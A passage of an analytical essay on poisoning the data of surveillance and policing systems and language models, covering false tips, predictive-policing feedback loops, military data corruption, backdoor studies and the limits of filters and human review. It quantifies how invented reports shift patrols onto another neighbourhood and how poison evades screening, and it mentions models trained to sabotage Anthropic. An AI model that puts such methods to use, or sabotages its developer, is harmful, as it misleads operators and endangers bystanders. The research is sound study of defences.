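The group's website began blocking visitors who were outside Texas or hid their location with a VPN, according to SlashGear's *Texas Abortion Website Shows Blocked Messages Amid Fake Tips Campaign*. Then its hosting company, GoDaddy, removed it. The group found another host but soon had to disable the tip form, as The Daily Beast's *Anti-Abortion Whistleblowing Site Gets New Home* reported. GoDaddy told NPR that the site had broken its rule against collecting personal information without consent, so the publicity may have done more than the false tips to get the site removed.

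Stories about ICE's tip line show how easily people can overestimate a flood of false reports. In January 2025, social media users claimed that ICE had paused the line because most callers were reporting Elon Musk. PolitiFact rated this false. A recorded message did mention unusually high call volume, but nothing linked that to Musk. In April, The Daily Dot's *New White House tip line to report immigrants bombarded with calls* described a wave of demands to deport him, but these were replies to a White House post on X and didn't reach the tip line. Marcus's *Homeland Security urges Americans to report former lovers to ICE* reports that the line gets about 15,000 calls a month, so a thousand false tips would add about two days' work.

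ICE has used a language model to summarise web tips and suggest a category for each since May 2025, according to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory of AI systems. The software company Palantir supplies the system. The models' makers trained them on public data, and the entry states that there was no additional training on agency data. Human specialists then check tips against government databases, write reports and refer them, according to an ICE notice in the Federal Register.

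A false tip to ICE is a corrupted input. It can waste a specialist's time or send agents to the wrong address, but it doesn't poison the model. False tips could corrupt training only if ICE or a supplier trained a model on them, for example to predict which tips lead to an arrest.

Some opponents of ICE have tried to keep real tips from reaching it. The comedian Ben Palmer set up a parody site that collected reports meant for the agency, and DHS responded with a "Be on the Lookout" alert to law enforcement, according to Raw Story's *DHS on the lookout for prankster who set up fake ICE tipline*. IBTimes UK's *Comedian's Fake ICE Tipline Catches a Teacher* reported that Palmer published recordings of the callers. His site adds nothing false to ICE's records, so the agency has nothing to filter out.

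Supporters of an operator can also use floods of false reports. IREHR's *MAGA Targets App That Warns of ICE Presence* (2025) documents posts that urged people to send false sightings to an app that warns immigrants about ICE, in the hope of making it useless. An app run by volunteers may have fewer people to check reports than a federal agency does.

### Junk licence plates

A shop called Adversarial Fashion sells the clothing that Smart describes, printed with plate numbers that put junk entries into licence-plate databases. If a printed number matches a real car's plate, the database records that car somewhere it has never been, and its owner may have to explain the false record.

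Plate readers in a city can log thousands of cars an hour, so even if police trained a model on the database, perhaps to flag unusual journeys, a few people in patterned shirts would supply a tiny share of the records. Smart gives no figures for the clothing's effect, but she says such tactics can also be a form of protest. Members of London's Dazzle Club, for instance, walked the streets in makeup designed to confuse face recognition, mainly to object to its use by police.

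### How patrols create the records that attract patrols

Crime forecasting is the clearest case of policing software that retrains on new records. The older method, hot-spot policing, sends officers to places with a lot of recorded crime. Predictive policing uses a model that also accounts for when the crimes happened. A well-known example, PredPol, borrows its mathematics from earthquake aftershocks:

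forecast for an area = background rate + the sum, over past incidents, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the incident)

Here θ is the expected number of further incidents that each incident triggers, and ω determines how fast this effect fades. If ω is 0.1, the effect halves in about seven days.

The formula contains only recorded incidents. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines the case where the officers sent out by the model also produce those records. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods, North and South, and a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either. For historical reasons, North has 60 recorded incidents and South has 40, so the model sends 60 of the next 100 patrols to North. On average, they find six crimes there, and the other 40 patrols find four in South. The records now stand at 66 and 44, which is still 60%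 to 40%. The model keeps sending 60% of patrols to North, although the neighbourhoods are identical, because each gets new records in proportion to its old ones.

A small real difference in crime between the two areas makes the problem worse. Suppose a patrol has an 11% chance of finding a crime in South and a 10% chance in North. Ensign and colleagues aim to allocate patrols in proportion to crime, so South should get 52.4% of them. But even if the model starts from that split, 54.8% of the new records come from South, because it gets more patrols and each one finds slightly more crime. South's share of patrols keeps rising, and it eventually gets all of them.

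This can take a very long time. If both neighbourhoods start with 50 records and the model keeps every record, South's share takes roughly 67,000 patrols to reach 60%. Bigger differences between the neighbourhoods speed this up, and so does deleting old records, because new ones then make up more of the total. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use and deleting about 1% of records a day. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the model eventually sent it all of them.

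*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) suggests that hot-spot policing, the older method, also has the problem. The study simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Predictive policing was more accurate than hot-spot policing and on average less biased over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some versions the feedback loop sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, whereas an earlier study of Oakland found that it sent too many to minority and low-income ones.

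### Incidents that residents report

Outsiders can phone in false reports to the police, although they can't write officers' patrol records. How easily they can poison a police forecasting system therefore depends on whether it learns from incidents that residents report, incidents that officers discover, or both.

False reports have almost no effect on a model that uses only discovered incidents, though a false call could affect it indirectly if the responding officer finds and records an unrelated offence. But this kind of model is also the most prone to runaway feedback. Residents' reports limit that feedback because they don't depend on where patrols go. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, giving reported and discovered incidents equal weight in the Oakland example reduces the busier area's share from 100% to about 60%, close to the correct 56.7%. In their simulations, however, PredPol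 itself still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, warns that feedback loops are possible with victimless offences such as drug crimes, where police have more discretion over enforcement. A police force can reduce this problem by training its system on crimes that victims report, but the system then relies on data that outsiders can supply.

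Ensign and colleagues proposed an automatic correction. If 90% of patrols go to North, the software discards 90% of the incidents that officers discover there and only 10% of those they discover in South. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to about the right level. By design, the correction does not filter residents' reports, so it does nothing to stop false ones.

### Moving patrols onto other people

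Suppose residents of North want fewer police on their streets. North and South each produce 50 genuine reports a week, the force has 100 patrols, and a patrol finds as many incidents in one neighbourhood as in the other. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, each neighbourhood's long-run share of patrols then equals its share of the reports. Residents of North can't delete reports about their own streets, but they can invent reports about South. The table assumes the force counts every call as an incident.

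| False reports about South each week | False share of all reports | Patrols in North | Patrols in South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| 25 | 20% | 40 | 60 |
| 100 | 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 400 | 80% | 10 | 90 |

When the attack works as planned, every patrol that leaves North goes to South, and police stop, search and arrest people there more often because of crimes that never happened. The people of South could retaliate with false reports about North. If both sides sent equal numbers, patrols would return to 50 each, but the police would answer hundreds of pointless calls.

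Giving residents' reports less weight would slow the shift but not change these long-run figures, as long as the reports still have some weight. This is because officers find crimes in proportion to the number of patrols. With 25 false reports a week, 60 patrols in South find about six crimes and 40 in North find about four, so the officers' own records also show a 60 to 40 split. An analyst who checked the reports against those records would think they confirmed each other. The number of crimes found per patrol, which is the same in both places, would be a better check.

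Smaller numbers of false reports could also matter. Semsar and colleagues describe a study in which Brantingham added false crimes to real data in steps from 2% to 20%. The model's parameters shifted by more than one standard deviation once the additions reached 10%. Removing crimes had a similar effect only at higher percentages. In the example above, ten false reports on top of 100 genuine ones would move between four and five patrols.

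Resisters might spread false reports evenly to avoid diverting patrols to any one neighbourhood. Suppose 100 patrols were divided between North and South in proportion to reports, and North had 80 genuine reports and South had 20. Adding 50 false reports about each would cut North's patrols from 80 to 65 and raise South's from 20 to 35. With dozens of neighbourhoods, each would get fewer of the displaced patrols, but the total would stay the same.

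People can also move patrols by not reporting real crimes. Semsar and colleagues cite a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues. In it, districts where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their real crime rates. If North's residents made only 25 of their 50 genuine reports, its share of patrols would fall from 50% to 33%. But half of North's victims would get no help, and South would still receive the extra patrols.

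Where the patrols are sent affects how much harm they do. Semsar and colleagues draw on Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow* to argue that White communities often see police presence as a source of safety, while in Black neighbourhoods it causes fear and can escalate tension. A false report can also hurt someone long before the model retrains, because officers may respond to it within minutes.

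### Corrupting data as a military strategy

Armed forces have far more resources for this kind of deception than protesters do. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that the spread of AI that analyses large amounts of data makes corrupting data a possible military strategy. The US military uses one such system, Maven, for tasks including targeting decisions in its conflict with Iran. Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar tools.

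Decision support systems sift large volumes of data and recommend actions to commanders. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that failures in these systems could lead to misidentified targets even when a human is formally in control.

An enemy can corrupt a military AI system's current inputs or its training data. If the software classifies an inflatable tank as a real one, the error ends once an analyst recognises the decoy. Altered pictures in the training data could make the software misclassify every later scene of the same kind. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* gives the example of a surveillance model that misinterprets a battlefield because it was trained on contaminated terrain data. The paper treats poisoning both as a covert weapon that the United States might use and as a threat to American systems.

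OODA Loop's *Information Integrity Is a National Security Must* describes reports that Russia is spreading falsehoods online so that future AI models will learn them. These falsehoods would corrupt the models' training, whereas chatbots found the hot-dog hoax through live search.

Bresnick and Probasco add that data corruption could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. Armies and civilians often rely on the same maps, satellite pictures and phone records. A force that falsified phone locations to hide its troops could also mislead rescue teams, who may not know about the tampering when they use the data to look for survivors.

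A misled system may also pick out civilians as targets. In a paper covered by Defense One (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute argue that using commercial AI models for military purposes would make innocent people more likely to become targets because of bad data, and that adversaries could easily game these tools. As with the patrols, false data that hides one group may direct the system towards another. If an army has already decided to strike something that night, a successful deception can move the strike from a weapons store to an apartment block.

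## What human review adds to automated checks

Many of the attacks described so far got past an automatic check. It is harder to tell whether a human reviewer would have stopped them, because none of the experiments ran the same attack with and without one. The table compares the main cases, all of which come from experiments and simulations except Tay and Gmail.

| Case | Poisoned share | Training window | Source of labels | Checks | Measured effect | Recovery |
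|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | User tests before launch | Abusive tweets, but no proof of lasting change | Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours |
| Votes on a chatbot's answers | 10% | One set of 2,000 records | Users' votes | None | Model chose a false claim 51% of the time, up from 5% | Not tested |
| Intrusion detector | 16% of traffic | 1,000 requests | Its own verdicts | Rejects traffic outside the normal region | Attack got through (failed at 14%) | Easy if it still accepts honest traffic |
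| Backbone traffic detector | Traffic grew 5% a week | One week | Its own verdicts | Discards flagged traffic | Missed half of floods after three weeks | Needs data from before the attack |
| SpamBayes | 1% | One set of 10,000 emails | Correct "spam" labels | None | Misclassified 36% of legitimate mail | Retrain without the attack messages |
| False reports to Gmail | Unknown | Continuous updates | Users' votes and Google's classifiers | Several separate signals | None published | Fast, through honest votes |
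| Language model backdoor | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | One full training run | None (learns from the text itself) | None | Gibberish after the trigger | Slow or expensive |
| Loans | 1.25% | 800 past loans | Real repayments | The bank's lending decision | Nine fewer wrongful refusals | Hard, because no record is false |
| Freelancers' CVs | Under 0.5% | 25,000 CVs | The group itself | None | Reliable control of marked CVs | Easy once the operator knows the signal |
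| Face login | Up to half the template | Keeps every picture | Its own matches | Similarity threshold | Over 70% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts | Delete the added pictures |
| Cloaked photos (LowKey) | All of a user's photos | Keeps every photo | Names attached to photos | None | Amazon's service identified 0.6% of pictures, down from 93.7% | Easy with a different network |
| Censorship model | Varied | One set of posts | A company's censorship model | None | Less accurate, by an unpublished amount | Hard, because similar posts barely helped |
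| Crime forecasts | 10% | Unknown | Recorded crimes | None | Parameters shifted by over one standard deviation | Not tested |

The share of poisoned data does not by itself predict whether an attack succeeds. Poisoning 0.00016% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, while an attack on the intrusion detector failed at 14%. Many of the successful attacks targeted something that clean data rarely cover, such as an unusual dash or one person's face, so few clean examples contradicted the poisoned ones. The poisoned records also looked ordinary under any checks applied to them. The intrusion detector and the face login compared each new record with a standard that the attacker had already begun to shift.

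A person could intervene when the system admits new data, when it labels that data, before a new model goes live, or when the operator restores an old one.

### Admitting data: statistical filters

Most automated admission checks look for records that differ from the rest. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters on simple classifiers, with each filter discarding the most unusual 5% of each class. One removed records far from the average of their class. Another, the "slab" filter, measured that distance only along the line between the two classes' averages. The other three removed records that a trained model fitted badly, that did not match the main patterns in the data, or that lay far from their five nearest neighbours.

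The filters stopped the older attacks that the researchers tried, but new attacks designed to evade them got past all five with only 3% poisoned data. The new attacks raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. One method was to place the poisoned records close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal. An attacker can get around a check for exact duplicates by varying each copy slightly.

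A person might have caught some of this poison. The spam filter's training set had 4,137 emails, so 3% is about 124 messages. The filters used only word counts, and Koh and colleagues note that a poisoned record might not correspond to any grammatical sentence. However, they were interested in datasets too large for anyone to read, and they assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the clean data, the test set and the training method.

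Filters do better when they rely on data that the attacker can't change. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) studied classifiers that learn from one example at a time, with 10% of the stream poisoned. They compared the slab filter with a limit on the size of each input and a limit on its distance from the average of its class. They calculated the class averages from a clean starting set, so the poison could not shift them. The streams contained 400 or 1,000 examples of tumours, handwritten digits, pictures of bags and sandals, or film reviews.

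The slab filter was the most effective on all four kinds of data, and the size limit was the least effective overall. In a separate test where the attacker added all the poison at the end, the slab filter could resist every attack while keeping 70% to 80% of the honest examples. An adapted version of Koh and colleagues' attack did not work on streams because it ignored the order of the data. Very strict filters did worse than moderate ones because they discarded too many honest examples and slowed learning.

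Difficult tasks were also easier to poison. Wang and colleagues calculated the effect of adding one poisoned example for every ten honest ones when the only filter was the size limit. If each honest example contained all the information the classifier needed, the attacker could cause errors on at most 10% of them. If each example contained information about only one of 10,000 features, the attacker could almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million. A police classifier that has to learn thousands of slang terms is probably closer to the second case.

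### Admitting data: language models as screeners

A language model can read a record, not just measure it, so it might take over some of a human reviewer's work. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a language model removed every record containing a standard backdoor trigger. Simpler software can also catch crude poison. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all the poisoned text, which the researchers had not tried to disguise, as low quality.

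Draganov and colleagues then designed poison that is much harder to find. They told a model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They deleted every answer in which their filters detected a hint of the subject. The remaining answers, such as a short definition of a software interface, looked harmless. A language model given the subject and a full description of the attack removed at most 5.8% of them, which is about the rate at which such a model flags clean answers.

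After training on the remaining answers, GPT-4.1 named the UK as its favourite 56% of the time. It did so 50% of the time when the researchers removed a random tenth of the answers instead, and 44% when another model reworded every answer. Anthropic had earlier described hidden habits that passed only between copies of the same base model, but this attack also worked between different base models.

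These results may not help resisters much. In the main tests, all the training data were poisoned, and success depended on the share of poisoned records, not the number. Resisters who supplied 1% of the data would probably achieve far less.

Other recent tests used much smaller shares of poisoned data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones. Most versions of the anomaly detectors and the language-model judge caught none of the poison, and the best scored 0.378 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) poisoned 1% of 10,000 examples. Discarding the half that the model fitted worst removed 48% of the poison, about the same as discarding half at random.

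A filter that rejects badly written text can favour the attacker. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports an average perplexity of 7.8 for poisoned answers and 14.1 for clean ones, meaning the poisoned text was more predictable. But attackers still have to get their data selected. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) points out that most earlier studies put poisoned data straight into the training set, while many developers first select data for quality and screen out harmful content, so published success rates may be too high.

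Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked language models to read a whole training set and predict whether it would make another model misbehave. Leading models scored 0.48 to 0.65 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A more structured system scored 0.80. One model investigated the data and wrote a report, another rated how strongly the data encouraged misbehaviour, and a statistical formula combined the ratings with past results. The system also helped to find harmful records that a content filter had missed. Removing such records usually improved behaviour on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

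Review is difficult partly because a record's effect can depend on the rest of the data. In a further experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird 600 times, and each answer was one of 208 real but obsolete names from an 1838 book. A model trained on these answers alone rarely behaved oddly. When the researchers added 20,000 answers that gave other users names still in use, the model adopted a 19th-century persona in 72% of its answers to Michael. A birdwatcher might notice that the names were old, but would be unlikely to predict this result.

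### Admitting data: what people notice

Human reviewers are good at spotting wrong labels and much worse at spotting subtle changes to the examples themselves. In *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), experts filtered out 91.67% of the poisoned examples when the attacker had changed only the labels, but missed 85% or more with some other attacks. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), people reviewing training code easily found crude poison but could not distinguish a stealthier version from normal code.

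Human reviewers may miss poisoned images even when they have been told what to look for. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a test in which 20 people tried to pick the poisoned picture out of sets of five. The researchers had told them what such poison typically looks like, but they did no better than guessing.

People sometimes catch what software misses. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) reports a test in which six doctoral students looked for poison among 100 sentences. One sentence was poisoned and had passed every automated defence in the study, and two of the students found it. The researchers drew no conclusions from such a small test.

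Most reviewers can read only a sample. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 records chosen at random from a very large set. If a fraction p of the records are poisoned, the chance of seeing none is:

(1 − p)^200

If 1% are poisoned, the chance is about 13%. If 0.1% are poisoned, it is about 82%.

A reviewer may read a poisoned record without recognising it. If the reviewer recognises one in three, the chance of finding none rises to 51% when 1% of the records are poisoned, and to 94% when 0.1% are. With 0.1% poisoned, the reviewer would have to read about 9,000 records to have a 95% chance of recognising at least one. At 30 seconds each, that would take 75 hours.

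Human reviewers may miss a larger share of poisoned posts as those posts become rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of people searching pictures for a target, in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% or more simply because targets became rare. Professionals miss rare targets too, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect "particularly stubborn". These figures may not carry over to reading posts, which is a different task from searching pictures.

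Reviewers find far more poisoned data when software selects what they read. In the earlier example of the police training set, resisters wrote 2,000 of the 3,000 posts containing a certain phrase. A reviewer who reads 200 posts at random from all 800,000 has a 61% chance of seeing none of theirs. If the software flags the phrase because it has suddenly become common, the reviewer can read ten posts that contain it, and about seven will be poisoned. Software can find the cluster, but a person who follows the news may be better able to tell whether it reflects new slang, a real event or a campaign.

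### Labelling

A person who labels posts can recognise sarcasm, quotation or a malicious report. Software is better at detecting that the same 500 accounts always report the same people, because no single post shows that pattern.

Human labels do not stop clean-label poisoning, because the labels are correct. The SpamBayes attack messages really were spam, and the group's loans really were repaid. Wang and colleagues analysed this mathematically for classifiers that learn from a stream. Attackers can succeed quickly if they can find suitable examples whose honest labels push the classifier towards their goal. If all the honestly labelled examples push it the other way, the attack fails however many they use. The researchers did not test this on real data, because they had no suitable way to simulate the labeller.

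In the invented police force, officers already judge the roughly 1,079 posts that reach their queue each week, but the training software doesn't use their findings. Training on those findings would add human labels with little extra work. But it would correct only false positives, because a poisoned post that scores low never reaches an officer. To catch those posts, the force would also have to send officers some low-scoring posts, chosen at random or because they belong to an unusual cluster.

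### Releasing the new model

An automated release check can run thousands of tests in minutes and apply the same standard every time, but it finds only the failures that someone thought to test for. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) gives an example from software that sorts security alerts. Before training on such alerts, two small models scored only 17% to 18% overall, though they never dismissed the alerts that the attacker wanted to hide. Training on poisoned data greatly raised a model's overall score but made it fail completely on those alerts, so an operator who compared only overall scores would have released it.

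A human reviewer can invent a new test, such as checking how the police classifier treats posts about next week's march. Reviewers can also notice that something is wrong without being able to measure it, as some of OpenAI's testers did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI released that version anyway, so reviewers also need the authority to stop a release.

How well people detect poisoning seems to depend heavily on their tools. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) reports a study in which 15 people with some knowledge of machine learning tried to identify poisoned image classifiers. They worked in three groups of five, each with different tools, and the groups' average accuracy on the poisoned classifiers was 97%, 80% and 8%. The groups were small, but the difference is large.

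Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a person working with an automated auditor at Anthropic. The two identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the three models had not learned to hide their behaviour, and a backdoor would hide it. When Draganov and colleagues questioned their poisoned models directly, another model judged that something was wrong in every case, compared with 30% for a clean model. This method did much worse on models that showed the poisoned behaviour only after a trigger.

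### Restoring an old model

Software is best at detecting and responding to sudden failures. It can restore last week's model within minutes, while a human team may have to meet first. Gradual poisoning makes it harder to choose which version to restore. If resisters have been poisoning the police classifier for three weeks, last week's model has already learned from two weeks of their posts, and the next retraining will use those posts again unless someone removes them.

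A human reviewer can look outside the data for evidence of when an attack began. Poison Fountain and r/poisonai both recruited in public, so anyone who read their pages would know roughly what date to start checking from. A reviewer can also judge whether resisters set off false alarms on purpose to make an intrusion detector stop learning.

### Why removing reviewers could help resisters

Without human reviewers, there may be nobody to compare the data with what is happening outside the system. If resisters taught the invented police force's classifier that the name of a banned march is harmless, the new model would pass the release test, but an officer who had heard of the march could spot the problem immediately.

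Another AI system may not provide that outside check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI research agents tend to make the same mistakes because they share weights and training data. The same could happen if an operator used one language model to classify posts and to screen the model's training data. Human reviewers also share biases, but those biases are less likely to match the model's.

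Mistakes also spread faster without human review. A system that retrains every five hours, as Cursor's can, produces about 33 new models a week, and each one may help label the data for the next. If a person must approve every release and does so once a week, at most one poisoned model can go live each week.

Frequent retraining also gives resisters more attempts. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, 33 attempts would have an 82% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a fixed filter will reject the same trick every time, but resisters who can see the results can adjust their approach, as the face login attacker did with each new pair of glasses.

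### Why removing them could protect the operator

A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each post can read 4,800 of the police force's 100,000 new posts in a 40-hour week. Software can screen all of them and compare each with millions of older ones, though the cost is not negligible. *ToxScreen* (2026) used a small model to judge about 24,000 candidate names in a test for poisoning because calling a stronger model for each would have been "prohibitively expensive".

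Requiring a person to approve updates delays repairs as well as attacks. Gmail, for example, would have lost the benefit of continuously updating its reputation scores if a reviewer had needed to approve each change.

A reviewer who sympathises with the people under surveillance, or who takes a bribe, could also approve a large batch of poisoned data or tell resisters which records get rejected. Automation reduces this risk because fewer people have the opportunity, but engineers can still change the software. No one seems to have measured well how often reviewers of coercive systems help resisters in these ways.

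Removing human reviewers helps resisters most when the system gets its labels from its targets or its own output, has no trusted data to compare against, and faces a slow or narrow attack that depends on what words mean. The operator gains more from automation when the poison is crude or visible only as a pattern across many accounts, honest users supply most of the labels, and engineers have an old version they know is clean.

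How much protection a force loses by cutting human review also depends on what the reviewers were doing. If 0.1% of posts are poisoned, a force loses little protection when it stops reading 200 random posts a week. It loses much more if it removes the person who investigates sudden clusters and can block a release.

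## What poisoning costs resisters and how states can respond

A coercive system with weak checks can still be hard to poison. Resisters have to know what it trains on, recruit enough people, find out whether the attack worked, and hide who they are. Businesses that pay to manipulate chatbots can get much of this done for a few hundred dollars, but people under surveillance may be unable to do any of it.

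### Finding out whether it worked

In March 2026, China Central Television (CCTV) investigated the trade in manipulated AI answers. At its request, an industry insider invented a smartwatch with "black hole-level battery life" and spread fake reviews of it. Bandurski (2026), in the China Media Project's *AI Poisoning*, reports that a popular chatbot soon recommended the watch. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) adds that just over ten fake articles got two AI models to rank it highly within days. Chinese media call this "AI poisoning", but the fastest results almost certainly come from chatbots finding junk through live search, as in the hot-dog hoax.

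The sellers know which platforms to post on. Bandurski cites a Chinese newspaper's finding that the most vulnerable models draw heavily on platforms such as Douyin and Bilibili, where almost anyone can publish. The sellers can check whether the poisoning worked by asking the chatbot. A three-month subscription to a poisoning service costs 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765), and customers have to keep paying for as long as they want the result. One provider told CCTV that AI platforms change their algorithms every week, so his company has to keep feeding them new material, according to Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”* (2026).

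The targets of a police system usually can't query it. They may learn what it trains on only from a leak, a purchasing contract or an employee, and they may have to judge the results by who gets a visit from the police. Suppose the invented police classifier flags 80% of a certain kind of post and officers visit one in ten of the flagged authors, so 8% of authors get a visit. If poisoning halves the flag rate, the share visited falls to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual level of statistical significance, resisters would need about 550 test posts before the attack and 550 after it, and those posts would lead to about 66 police visits.

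### When the data carry a name

Poisoning is more likely than evasion to leave evidence, because it works only if the operator uses the data, and most operators keep what they train on. If each record is tied to a verified identity, the operator can also tell who supplied it. Resisters risk being caught for as long as the records exist, because a detector invented years later can still find old poisoned data.

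In the police training set example, 1,000 ordinary posts contain a certain phrase and resisters add 2,000 more. If 200 resisters write ten posts each and ordinary users write one each, the police can rank accounts by how often they used the phrase, and the top 200 will all be resisters. If 2,000 resisters write one post each, the ranking can't distinguish them from ordinary users. To question everyone who used the phrase, the police would have to question 3,000 people, a third of them innocent. But spreading the posts out this way takes ten times as many participants, and each needs instructions that would show intent if the police found them.

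A record is also stronger evidence of poisoning when the information in it is false. A borrower who repaid a loan on time has nothing to explain, and someone who used a common phrase in a harmless post can say it meant nothing. A person who used their own phone to report an invented burglary would find it much harder to give an innocent explanation.

China already requires people to register for phone, internet and banking services under their real names. The Ministry of Public Security published a draft cybercrime law on 31 January 2026 that would require platforms to check identities again when an account shows "abnormal operations", according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026). Serious violations could bring 15 days' detention and fines of up to 5 million yuan (about $725,000), and the authorities could stop offenders leaving the country for up to three years afterwards. The draft's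 offences include "disrupting online order" and "disseminating false information", which look broad enough to cover most poisoning campaigns.

Nie (2026) writes in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* that China's draft cybercrime law also bans privacy tools based on their function, regardless of the user's intent. In July 2026, the ministry was still working to get the law passed, according to Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026). But Human Rights Watch notes that China's Criminal Law already provides prison terms for cybercrime.

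A verified identity can also incriminate the wrong person. If someone hijacks an account, as spammers do with email, every record they poison carries the owner's name.

### Defences that also stop protest

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) argues that securing AI against attack has political effects. For example, a face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. Security researchers would call both attackers, and a defence that works against the robber also works against the protester.

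They describe an imagined contest between a state that uses face recognition to suppress a peaceful protest and the people it is looking for:

1. The protesters cover their faces with masks.
2. The state adopts software that can recognise partly covered faces, and the protesters switch to clothing with patterns that confuse it.
3. The state adds a published toolkit that defends against such patterns, and the protesters try 3D-printed glasses.
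4. The state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

Everyone in that city now lives under more intrusive surveillance than before the protest. Albert and colleagues acknowledge that the example may seem far-fetched, and it doesn't show that resistance causes the escalation, since a state might buy gait recognition anyway. The protesters also use only evasion, not poisoning. Poisoners could lose even more when the state switches from faces to gait, because months of work on the face data would become worthless.

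Albert and colleagues make a similar argument about attacks that extract information from a model. One type can reveal whether a particular photo was in the training data, which might help the person pictured to sue. Blocking that attack protects people's privacy from criminals but also makes it harder for targets to find out what data the system was trained on.

Albert and colleagues recommend that companies refuse to help customers strengthen systems against people who are resisting human rights abuses. They also suggest that products should log attacks and perhaps shut down when someone misuses them. They concede that voluntary measures have had limited success in preventing abuses of commercial spyware. The police could also use a log of attacks as a list of suspects.

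### What each countermeasure costs the operator

Most ways of keeping poison out also reduce what the operator learns from honest people. Punishment does this by frightening them. If police arrested everyone who used the suspicious phrase, they would arrest 1,000 innocent people, and others would write less or write more cautiously, which would make the next model's training data worse. Requiring police to prove intent in court avoids some of that damage, but investigators then have to spend time on each case, and the police may have to disclose what the system trains on.

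Requiring verified identity works well against people who invent reports, but it also deters witnesses who fear the criminals or the police. Suppose a tip line receives 100 genuine and 100 false reports a week. If an identity check cuts these to 60 and 5, the false share falls from 50% to about 8%, but the police lose 40 genuine reports a week.

An operator could instead give less weight to data from groups it distrusts. Suppose a minority writes 10,000 of a week's 100,000 posts, and 1,000 of those are poisoned. If each of the minority's posts counts for a fifth of an ordinary one, the poisoned share falls from 1% to about 0.2%. But this does little to protect a slang term that only the minority uses, because the honest uses lose as much weight as the poisoned ones. The model also learns less about how the minority speaks, so it will probably misjudge the minority's members more often. Those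 errors harm the minority, and they also harm the operator if it cares about accuracy.

Data bought from elsewhere costs money and may not fit the people the system watches, as Chinese censors find with foreign text. Suitable data may also be scarce. In Zou (2025), *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, Zhang Xi, a cybersecurity professor in Beijing, estimates that Chinese text makes up only 1.3% of the world's large-model datasets. He says the shortage pushes developers towards machine-translated and synthetic text. He wants China to build national public data platforms, which would be easier to guard than the open web. But poison that got into one could reach every developer who used it.

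More sensors make poisoning harder because resisters have to feed consistent false data to several of them. Someone who files a false report about a street can't easily make a camera there show the same thing. But the operator has to buy, connect and maintain the equipment, and new cameras may provoke more resistance. If the new system also updates its own records, resisters may be able to poison those too.

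The surest protection is to stop learning from the public, but the model then falls behind as people change how they talk and behave. Commercial operators seem reluctant to accept this. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction* reports that nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China train on users' data unless the user opts out, and calls a proposed requirement to get separate consent "pretty burdensome". Freezing a model also keeps any poison already in it, so the operator should first go back to a version it knows is clean.

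A state that already has real-name registration will probably find identity checks and punishment the cheapest options, because other people bear much of the burden. An operator that answers to courts and voters has more reason to pay for trusted data and human review.

### State warnings and the law

China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, warned about contaminated training data on 5 August 2025. Zou reports that the ministry cited research in which training data with 0.01% false text raised harmful outputs by 11.2%. The ministry called for closer supervision of data sources, risk assessments and systematic cleaning. Zhang went further and called for laws to make malicious poisoning a crime. He counted content that contradicts China's "core socialist values" as poisoning, so a sincere political opinion could count as an attack.

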